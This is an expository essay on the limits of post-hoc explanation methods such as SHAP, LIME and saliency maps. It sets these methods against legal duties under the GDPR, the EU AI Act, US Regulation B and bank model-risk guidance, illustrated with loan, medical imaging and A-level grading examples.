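| Duty | What a technique could contribute | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Have grounds for an automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Nothing | A contract that makes it necessary, a law that authorises it, or explicit consent |
| Tell people about automated decisions in advance (GDPR, Articles 13 and 14) | A summary of which inputs usually matter | A clear notice at the right time |
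| Give people their data on request (GDPR, Article 15) | Nothing | A copy of the data, including any profile it generated |
| Explain the decision (GDPR, Article 15) | Counterfactuals and tests of which inputs changed the result | A record of the model, data and cut-off it used, and a plain account of the procedure |
| Justify withholding a trade secret (GDPR, Article 15) | Little | Documentation that an authority or court can examine |
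| Allow human intervention and a challenge (GDPR, Article 22) | Material for the reviewer | A reviewer with the time and authority to change the decision |
| Help deployers use the system (AI Act, Article 13) | Explanations that accompany each score | Instructions, including the system's limitations |
| Explain the system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Some of the main elements of the decision | An account of what the software did and what people did |

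The handbooks are most useful for the fourth duty, but even here the bank must first know which version of the model scored the woman, on which data, and what happened after the score came back. CK's case shows what can happen without this information. The company told her one result while the refusal rested on another, and the Court of Justice held that the company had to explain how it reached the result behind the refusal. If the bank has since retrained its model, a data scientist who runs SHAP on the current version will be explaining a different model from the one that scored the woman.

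The European data protection regulators' guidelines, which the Court cited, also recommend giving people information that no technique can compute. State and colleagues report that the guidelines suggest explaining why the organisation considers each category of data relevant, as well as which categories it uses and how it builds the profile. A SHAP value can show that postcode affected the score, but the bank has to justify using postcode. In the guidelines' credit example, the lender also tells the applicant that it regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them fair, effective and unbiased. A bank has to carry out such tests and keep the results before it tells applicants the same thing.

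Manning's phrase "GDPR-compliant AI systems" overstates what a system's design can achieve. The same model could be lawful at a bank that has valid grounds for automated decisions and a working appeals process, but unlawful at a bank with neither, even if both send identical explanations.

Human review is the duty that a data scientist can most easily undermine while trying to help, for example by giving the reviewer the model's score with a chart of the reasons for it. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the chart may make the reviewer more likely to accept the score even when it is wrong, and a reviewer who nearly always accepts the score does little for the applicant. The bank could ask the reviewer to read the application and the applicant's objections, and write down a provisional view, before seeing the score or the chart.

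## What do United States lending and banking rules require?

In the United States, the bank would owe the woman reasons even if a loan officer had refused her without using a model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. The act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice, which must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the duty covers businesses as well as consumers, and existing accounts as well as new applications.

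A bank has 30 days to tell a loan customer its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. It may owe her a notice even if she only asked whether she would qualify. The law treats her question as an application if the bank evaluates her information and tells her it would not approve the loan.

### What the notice must say

Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for denying credit to be specific and to include the main ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. A bank that rejected an applicant because her predicted risk was 30% and its limit was 20% therefore can't give that as the reason.

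The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a bank gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the bank used a scoring system, it may name only factors the system scored and may not leave out a factor that was a main reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

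This makes it a legal requirement that the lender's explanation be faithful. The CFPB also requires the lender to disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. Bhattacharya's first criterion is that an explanation should agree with what the reader already believes. A lender that followed this advice here by giving a more familiar reason would break the rule.

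But a lender does not have to explain how the model works, or how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The letter may say "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. The woman's letter could list "amount of debt" as a reason without explaining it, which is less than the European Court of Justice required for CK. Even if the bank's neural network combined her debt with her income through thousands of weights, the bank would not have to mention them.

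Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons next to checkboxes. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* warns that a lender can't tick the closest item if the real factor isn't on the list. For example, a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it didn't use.

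The data scientist also has to know at which stage the bank refused the woman. If she passed the model's screening and a loan officer then turned her down, the bank must draw its reasons from what the officer reviewed, and a SHAP plot of the model's score is irrelevant. If her score fell in a grey area and the officer decided after looking at her file, the bank must draw its reasons from both stages. If the bank refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give her bankruptcy as a reason.

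A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, and the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

### From attributions to ranked reasons

A lender with a complex model can turn attributions into a letter in five steps. It calculates an attribution for each input, keeps those that counted against the applicant, combines inputs that belong to the same reason, sorts the results, and puts the top few into words. The lender's choices in two of these steps can change the letter.

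The first is the reference group, because an attribution always compares the applicant with someone. For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts either applicants who just passed or all applicants. The lender compares her score on each factor with the group's average, and the reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below it. Suppose the bank used a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 200, and the woman scored 148.

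| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Income | 40 | 55 | 15 | 58 | 18 |
| Payment history | 45 | 55 | 10 | 75 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 33 | 40 | 7 | 42 | 9 |
| Total | 148 | 200 | 52 | 230 | 82 |

If the bank prints two reasons, the first method gives debt and income, and the second gives payment history and debt. Both letters describe the same scorecard accurately. The first is more useful to a woman who wants to qualify next time, because it compares her with people who barely qualified. The second compares her with applicants in general, many of whom passed easily. Regulation B lets the bank choose either method, and the bank doesn't have to tell her which group it used.

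For a scorecard like this, the common version of SHAP that varies inputs independently gives exactly the shortfalls in the table, with the sign reversed:

attribution of a factor = her points − average points in the reference group

The data scientist reproduces the first method by giving the software a sample of applicants who barely passed, and the second by giving it a sample of all applicants. A default sample, such as a random draw from the training data, may match neither group. If the training data contain only people who received loans, the letter will be based on comparing the applicant with past borrowers.

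A neural network has no separate points for debt, since the effect of the woman's debt may depend on her income. The CFPB allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but both of those assume that each factor has its own score. A lender that uses SHAP on a network has to argue that the comparison still makes sense, and another attribution method may rank the same inputs differently. The lender can at least test each reason. For debt, it can change the woman's figure to a typical one for the reference group and run the model again. If her score hardly changes, debt probably doesn't belong in the letter.

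The second choice is how to combine inputs. Suppose her card balance, car loan and number of open accounts added 4, 3 and 2 points to her predicted risk, and her income added 5. Adding the points for the three debt inputs gives 9, which puts debt first. LinkedIn's software ranks a group by its largest contribution, here 4, so it would put income first.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave more specific advice about complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender can't use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular also noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. Circular 2023-03, reproduced by Justia (2024), dealt with the sample forms and warned that a vague phrase such as "purchasing history" would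 probably not be enough if a lender had acted on where a customer shopped.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that it now wants to issue guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, that it is cutting back enforcement, and that nobody should have relied heavily on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but it will not enforce or rely on the circulars while it reviews them.

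The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B or its commentary, and a copy of the commentary from August 2026 still requires reasons to describe the factors actually scored. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit statement that lenders must validate post-hoc approximations, but the accuracy rule still implies it, because a lender that hasn't checked its approximation doesn't know whether its reasons are true. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases (NCLC, 2025). Courts may find the documents' reasoning persuasive, but a compliance officer should cite the regulation.

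In a separate change, the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B in April 2026, which affects the bias tests that several handbooks teach. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people. The article's list of core changes doesn't include adverse action notices.

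Suppose the data scientist finds that the bank's network refuses more Black applicants because it relies on postcode. Under the amended regulation, the unequal outcome alone is no longer a violation. But if postcode was a main reason for refusing the woman, the bank must still tell her so in its letter. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and adds that the rule doesn't change state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and still allows disparate impact claims.

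The rule may not last. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October 2026.

### What bank supervisors expect

An adverse action notice protects the applicant, but bank supervisors are also concerned with what happens to the bank if its model is wrong. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) on this "model risk". A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, summarises the guidance's three core elements of validation as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

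All three agencies replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the three elements, and they are easy to apply to the bank's credit model:

- To check conceptual soundness, validators examine its design, assumptions and data. They might ask why it uses postcode at all.
- For outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with results. If 1,000 borrowers each had a predicted risk of 10%, about 100 should default. If 160 do, the model is underestimating risk, and no SHAP plot would have revealed it.
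- Through monitoring, they look for changes after launch, such as a new group of customers whom the training data didn't cover.

Explanation techniques fall under the first element. The Federal Reserve says that for some models, a review of the theory behind the design may be less practical than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". This is sensible for a neural network, which has no economic theory for a validator to check. It is also a case of explanation as discovery, because the validator wants to know whether the model behaves reasonably and doesn't have to satisfy an applicant. But the guidance mentions interpretability measures only as an example, and it doesn't name SHAP or any other method.

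The new text also keeps "effective challenge", a critical review by objective experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. A data scientist who explains her own model to her manager hasn't met this standard, however good the explanation is. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even if the vendor won't share its code.

The 2026 guidance is not binding. It states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had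 relied heavily on the old framework, so many will probably keep its procedures for some time.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It covers the bank's credit network but not a language model that drafts the refusal letters, though the letters must still comply with Regulation B. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as listing "lack of explainability" among the problems of more advanced AI. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on how banks use such AI.

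The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary for everyone. O'Reilly's *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, the first chapter of the book by Hall, Curtis and Pandey, states that it "is not regulation and NIST is not a regulator". Following the framework does not guarantee that a bank's refusal letters are lawful. The framework lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including explainability and interpretability, and organises the work into four functions called map, measure, manage and govern.

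| | Regulation B | SR 26-2 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Guidance for banks | Voluntary |
| Applies to | Lenders | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Any organisation that chooses it |
| Main concern | The applicant | Losses and bad decisions caused by models | Trustworthy AI in general |
| Role of explanation | Accurate main reasons for a decision | One possible way to validate a model | One quality among several |

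### How Hall, Curtis and Pandey build on these rules

Hall, Curtis and Pandey recommend the banks' approach to everyone who builds high-risk systems. Their first chapter describes model risk management under SR 11-7, so readers will also need the 2026 text. Most of the advice concerns people. Developers are the first line of defence, independent validators the second and auditors the third. One executive should be accountable for failures, and some firms tie that executive's pay to how well the models perform.

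They also explain that validation often fails because companies judge testers by the same criteria as developers, which gives both a reason to hurry. For organisations that can't afford separate teams, they suggest weekly meetings where colleagues question the current design and seriously consider alternatives. They also recommend that teams compare a planned system with earlier failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did.

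In the introduction to their second chapter on O'Reilly's site, they write that post-hoc explanation has major pitfalls, but that using it with an interpretable model can overcome many of them. For example, anyone who doubts a SHAP value for the woman's debt can compare it with the points the scorecard gave her. A neural network assigns no such points.

They then use explanations for documentation, which records what the model does and why the team built it that way, and for recourse, which gives people a way to correct a wrong decision. A separate chapter covers debugging, the search for errors in the model itself. This order puts the choice of model before the choice of explanation technique, so it matters whether an interpretable model is less accurate.

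### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Bhattacharya tells readers that accuracy always trades off with interpretability. Rudin calls this a myth in the 2019 version of her paper on black-box models. She limits her claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes and debts, and doesn't say that a short decision tree can match a neural network at recognising photographs.

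Bhattacharya's view has some mathematical support. Letting a data scientist choose from all models, including the interpretable ones, can never worsen the best possible fit to the training data. But a lender cares about new applicants, and a flexible model may fit chance patterns in the old records. A restriction such as "more debt never lowers the risk" can prevent that. If the true relationship is simple, the simple model may predict new cases better. "Always" is therefore too strong, and the size of any trade-off has to be measured.

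Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Courts had used COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may draw on more than 130 items of information. An algorithm found three rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Breiman described how many different models can predict almost equally well, and Rudin argues that when this happens, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple.

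Her other argument is about faithfulness. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the bank may not know which ones. This is a serious problem for a lender that has to give accurate reasons to everyone it refuses.

Hall and Gill had accepted much of this by their second edition, which plays down the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Later evidence from tabular data mostly supports them. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model, the family that includes explainable boosting machines, with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off. The better model varied by dataset, so the two kinds may still differ in accuracy on a particular lender's data.

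The bank can compare an interpretable model with a neural network by training both on the same records and testing them on later applicants. If the neural network gets 50 more decisions right out of 10,000, the bank can weigh that gain against the work of validating the network's explanations. An interpretable model also takes work, because someone has to choose sensible inputs and check that each curve makes sense.

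### The A-level grades

Hall, Curtis and Pandey end their second chapter with a model that was easy to explain but still went badly wrong. In 2020 the pandemic forced the UK to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. In England, teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to stop schools from grading too generously. The model predicted how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned those grades in rank order. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates.

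Suppose no chemistry pupil at a school had earned a grade above B for three years. The school's best pupil in 2020 might have deserved an A, but the model would give her a B unless her class had unusually strong earlier results. About 39% of grades in England were lower than the teachers' estimates. After protests, the government abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them and let pupils keep their teachers' estimates if these were higher.

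Explaining what had happened did not require SHAP, because Ofqual had published a technical report of more than 300 pages and the main steps could be summarized in a paragraph. The pupil could be told briefly and accurately that her grade came from her school's past results and her place in her teacher's ranking. O'Reilly's summary of the case describes the model as explainable and "highly documented" but its decisions as unaccountable.

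The documentation helped critics see quickly that the method penalised strong pupils at schools with weak past results. It did little for the pupil with the B, who couldn't change her school's history or use the original appeals process to challenge her rank. She needed someone with the authority to review her work and change the grade before her university gave her place away.

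## Do the methods in the books show what a model computes?

Ofqual could publish its procedure because its staff had written it. Nobody writes the procedure inside a neural network, so a data scientist has to work out what the network computes. The handbooks' best-known tools for this are attributions and saliency maps. In Munn and Pitman's X-ray and retina cases, a map seems to have given the right answer, but it did so as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence came from other sources.

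### The pen marks

The X-ray map suggested that the model treated a radiologist's pen marks as a sign of disease. This explained why the model failed in hospitals, where it received images before a radiologist had marked them.

Retraining the model on images without the marks gave better evidence. The new model did about as well as the old one in testing and better in real use. So the unmarked images contained enough information to detect the disease, and the old model had probably learned a shortcut.

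A more direct test would keep the old model and change only the marks. The developers could erase them from a sick patient's image to see whether the score fell, then draw similar marks on a healthy patient's image to see whether it rose. Retraining on a new dataset gives weaker evidence because the new images may differ from the old ones in other ways.

The story is also hard to check. Munn and Pitman cite no paper for it in that chapter, though in a footnote they thank the US National Cancer Institute for access to images from a screening trial. A web search turns up no report by the developers, so readers can't find out how many images had marks or how much the hospital results improved.

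An experiment from September 2026, reported in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), deliberately produced the same kind of failure. Researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They chose the training images so that effusion went together with the view, or angle of the X-ray, at ten strengths from 0.50 to 0.95. Such a link can also occur in real data. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) explains that outpatients stand for one view while patients in hospital beds get another, so a model can learn to associate the bed with the illness.

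The researchers then generated a copy of each test image with the view changed and compared the classifier's predictions on the original, the copy and a control image. The classifier's performance on the altered copies fell towards chance as the bias in the training images grew. Its performance on the originals declined gradually, so a developer who checked only those would have missed most of the problem.

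### The retina

The retina case does have a primary source, and it contradicts part of the book's account. Munn and Pitman present the prediction of sex as an accidental and completely new discovery by doctors who had set out to detect disease. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) write in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that they designed the model to predict sex. Poplin and colleagues had already done this, and the doctors wanted to see whether they could match that result without writing code. Their model scored 0.93, compared with 0.97 for Poplin's team, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

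The best evidence that the model had learned something real about eyes was a test on other patients. The doctors trained it on about 174,000 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and it classified 86.5% of later images from the same study correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a different camera, it was right 78.6% of the time. If the model had relied only on a quirk in UK Biobank's files, it should have done little better than chance on the Moorfields photographs.

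Munn and Pitman report that the map of the optic nerve and blood vessels convinced the researchers, but Korot and colleagues say only that their maps "suggest" these regions matter. They put more emphasis on the fovea, the small central area of the retina that gives sharp vision. At Moorfields, the model was correct for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with a damaged one. This comparison isn't a clean experiment either, since damaged eyes may differ from healthy ones in other ways. Covering the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes would be a better test.

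Two details in the paper make the maps less convincing than they look in the book. The software generated them from an "edge optimized" version of the model, so they may not describe the model whose accuracy the paper reports. The maps also highlighted similar regions in photographs so poor that specialists couldn't see the retina's main structures properly, yet the model still classified 77% of those photographs correctly. Korot and colleagues think it was detecting slight differences in brightness that people can't see. If so, "it looks at the optic nerve" is a poor description of what the model does.

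A saliency map can also highlight plausible anatomy when the model is using something else in the same place. Lang and Cole-Lewis describe a Google tool that alters one visible attribute of a photograph at a time and keeps the changes that most affect a model's prediction. The tool was applied to models that used photographs of the outside of the eye. For a model that estimated blood sugar, one of these changes was a paler eyelid margin, which may reflect a real link with diabetes. Thicker eyeliner affected the prediction of a model that estimated haemoglobin, and women wear more make-up than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. A saliency map could have highlighted the edge of the eyelid in both cases, and a doctor might have believed both models.

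### Testing the ideas from the maps

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used maps only as a source of ideas. They trained their own network to predict sex from 4,746 images of healthy retinas, then listed every difference between men's and women's eyes suggested by what the explanation tools highlighted. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 differences that aren't real will pass a test by chance, so a long list is likely to produce false findings. They therefore used 100 new images to shorten the list and another 400 to test the remaining differences, five of which passed.

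| Feature of the retina | Difference | Effect size (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the network of vessels | More in men | 0.299 | 0.014 |
| Branches in the network | More in men | 0.272 | 0.016 |
| Area around the optic disc | Darker in men | 0.243 | 0.023 |
| Total length of the branches | Greater in men | 0.206 | 0.045 |
| Area covered by vessels in the upper temporal quarter | Larger in men | 0.194 | 0.048 |

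The result about brightness has some independent support. Researchers who measured young adults' eyes without a neural network found stronger green and blue in women's retinas than in men's, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023).

But the differences are small. The largest is in the number of nodes, and even there a randomly chosen man would have more than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time, if the measurements follow a bell curve. No single feature in the table could get a model close to 86% accuracy. The 400 images also show only how men's and women's eyes differ, not which differences the network uses. To show that the network uses the number of branches, someone would have to change the branches in an image and see whether the prediction changed.

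Researchers have now done this for a different prediction. In *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026), they made the vessels in retinal images more twisted, longer or wider by controlled amounts and watched how a classifier for diabetic eye disease responded. The response grew with the size of the change, in line with what doctors already knew about the disease. A matched control that disturbed pixels without changing the vessels' shape had less than about a tenth of the effect. The control was less convincing for a second disease, for which the researchers had few patients.

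It is still unclear which features models use to predict sex from retinal images. A 2025 study of people with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, found that heat maps mostly highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. Another team writes in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that the features behind these predictions remain hard to identify, even with heat maps.

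Medical researchers disagree about how far to trust a map that looks right. The review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends using maps to make sure that a model attends to plausible structures and not to artefacts. A study of an inherited eye disease, *Leveraging large scale deep learning models for diagnosis and visual outcome prediction*, concludes that its model learned the disease, on the grounds that the map matched what doctors see. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, another review, describes such maps as associative, not causal. It notes that several studies never checked whether the highlighted regions contained real lesions, and recommends testing models on altered images.

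The second review's advice is better. The eyeliner example shows why a plausible location isn't enough, and saliency maps can be unreliable even about location. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports on a comparison of saliency maps with human experts on chest X-rays. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, concluded that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". A map that differs from a radiologist's outline may still be accurate, though, if the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

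### Two loan models with the same explanation

Attributions for tabular data have a similar weakness, which is easier to see because a small example can be worked out in full. Suppose a bank is considering two models that give applicants points for a steady income and a long credit history, and it approves anyone with at least 15 points. Model A gives 20 points for the income, 10 for the history and a bonus of 30 for having both. Model B gives 35 and 25 for the same two, with no bonus.

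| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (refused) | 0 (refused) |
| Long history only | 10 (refused) | 25 (approved) |
| Steady income only | 20 (approved) | 35 (approved) |
| Both | 60 (approved) | 60 (approved) |

An applicant with neither the income nor the history gets 0 points from both models. The data scientist explains this score by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant who has both. Under model A, removing the reference applicant's income lowers the score by 50 points if it is removed first and by 20 if it is removed second, so the Shapley value for income is the average, −35. Removing the history lowers the score by 40 points if it is removed first and by 10 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is −25. Model B has no bonus, so the order doesn't matter, and the values are again −35 and −25.

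The SHAP plots would be identical and both would be correct, but the applicant would need different advice depending on the model. Building up a long credit history could qualify her under model B, but under model A the bank would still refuse her.

LIME might do better, depending on its settings. If it gives all four kinds of applicant equal weight, its simple model also assigns 35 points to income and 25 to history for both models. The more weight it gives to applicants like her, the closer its numbers for model A get to 20 and 10. The data scientist could also run the model on all four kinds of applicant. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there would be more than a million combinations, but testing whether any single change would get her approved would take only 20 runs.

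### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers inputs that can take many values, such as debt, so the two loan models illustrate it but aren't strictly a case of it. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over the reference data.
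- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have if it were the only one.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, the method behind the X-ray map. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference data lies outside the range the data scientist is asking about. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough that, for any model, it includes others that behave the same way near the applicant but follow different straight-line paths elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

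Now suppose the data scientist wants to use an attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the applicant, for example that more debt raises the predicted risk or that it lowers it. Her rule has a sensitivity, the chance it is guaranteed to detect a behaviour when the model has it, and a specificity, the chance it is guaranteed to rule the behaviour out when the model doesn't. The theorem states that

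specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If her rule is guaranteed to detect the behaviour in 90% of cases where it is present, it can be guaranteed to rule it out in at most 10% of cases where it is absent. She could get the same guarantee by ignoring the attribution and answering "yes" at random 90% of the time.

Two models whose only input is debt show how this happens. In both, an applicant who owes $30,000 has a predicted risk of 30%, and the reference applicant, who owes $10,000, has a risk of 10%. Any complete method must attribute the 20-point difference to debt. In the first model, risk rises steadily between the two amounts, so paying off $2,000 lowers the applicant's risk to 28%. In the second, risk climbs to 35% at $25,000 and then falls, so the same payment raises her risk to 32%. The attribution is the same in both because it depends on the model's output at the distant reference point,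 not only on its behavior near her.

A bank could rule out the second model with a monotonic constraint, one of the tools that Hall and Gill recommend. The bank would then know the direction of the effect, but not which change is enough to get a loan. Models A and B both satisfy the constraint, since neither takes points away for a higher income or a longer history.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a large family, so SHAP could still work better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. They show that even in a very simple family of curves, to which the theorem doesn't apply, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and varied one input at a time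 to find out how each network behaved. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, both for the direction of an effect and for whether the input had much effect at all.

LIME and two gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the inputs, sometimes did much better on the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result means less than it seems to, because the experiment treated individual pixels as inputs, while the X-ray team only needed to know whether a patch of pen strokes mattered.

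Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about a model and then running the model many times to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a model responds to small changes in a group of ten pixels, provided its output can't change too abruptly. By their formula, testing a single input would take only about five runs. Either test would probably take seconds on a small credit model.

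Scoring groups of inputs as well as single inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this as a remedy for another impossibility result, which holds for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. In the loan example, a separate score for having both a steady income and a long history would be 30 for model A and 0 for model B. But someone has to decide which groups to score, and 20 inputs already form 190 pairs.

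### When the methods disagree

Hall and Gill advised practitioners in 2018 to apply several techniques to a model and look for results that agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and found that 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, but 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists expected methods to agree on which inputs matter most, their order of importance and the direction of their effects, but not on the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

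Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets using rank correlation. This measure is 1 when two methods rank the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and negative when they tend to be reversed.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Records of defendants, 7 inputs | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants |
| Loan applications, 20 inputs | Generally more disagreement than for the defendants |
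| News articles | Most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position |
| Photographs, divided into regions | LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 |

The last two rows suggest that methods agree much more on parts of an image that a person would recognise than on individual pixels. The X-ray team used Integrated Gradients to score individual pixels, so another method might have highlighted a different part of the image.

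Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For model A, measuring what one change would do for the applicant gives 20 and 10, while SHAP gives 35 and 25. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. But data scientists often don't choose a method based on the question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and a habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%). In disagreements that involved the study's version of SHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time.

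The paper's most quoted figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how to, comes from only 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no answer. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it is troubling that only two people measured how well each explanation matched the model.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they show what a model computes, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training networks both to be accurate and to make explanation methods agree, so that a developer can set the amount of disagreement in advance. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but it also means that a bank could report strong agreement because it had trained its model to produce that agreement. And for models A and B, any number of complete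 methods could agree on −35 and −25, and the applicant still wouldn't know from them what to do.

### Who chooses the explanation?

If several explanations of the same decision are defensible, whoever delivers one can choose among them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they don't. The X-ray team wanted to find the fault in its own model, so it had no reason to prefer a map that made the model look good. But a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use to challenge the refusal.

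With Model A, the bank can change the explanation by choosing whom to compare the applicant with. If it chooses someone with a steady income but no long credit history, the attributions are −20 for income and 0 for history. If it chooses someone with a long history but no steady income, they are 0 for income and −10 for history. In the second case, the bank could tell her, with correct arithmetic, that her short credit history was the only reason for her score, although a longer one wouldn't get her the loan.

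Regulation B's commentary can narrow this choice. It accepts comparisons with applicants who just passed or with all applicants, which excludes a reference applicant whom the bank would have refused. In this example, comparing her with someone who just passed would give the right advice under both models. But real groups of applicants are more varied, and the lender still chooses the method and how to combine the inputs.

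Bordt and colleagues also doubt that outside examiners can solve the problem by testing explanations. An examiner who sees only the explanation and the decision can at best check whether the two are consistent. One who can run the model doesn't need the bank's explanation and would do better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties, and that anyone unwilling to leave the bank this discretion should require interpretable models.

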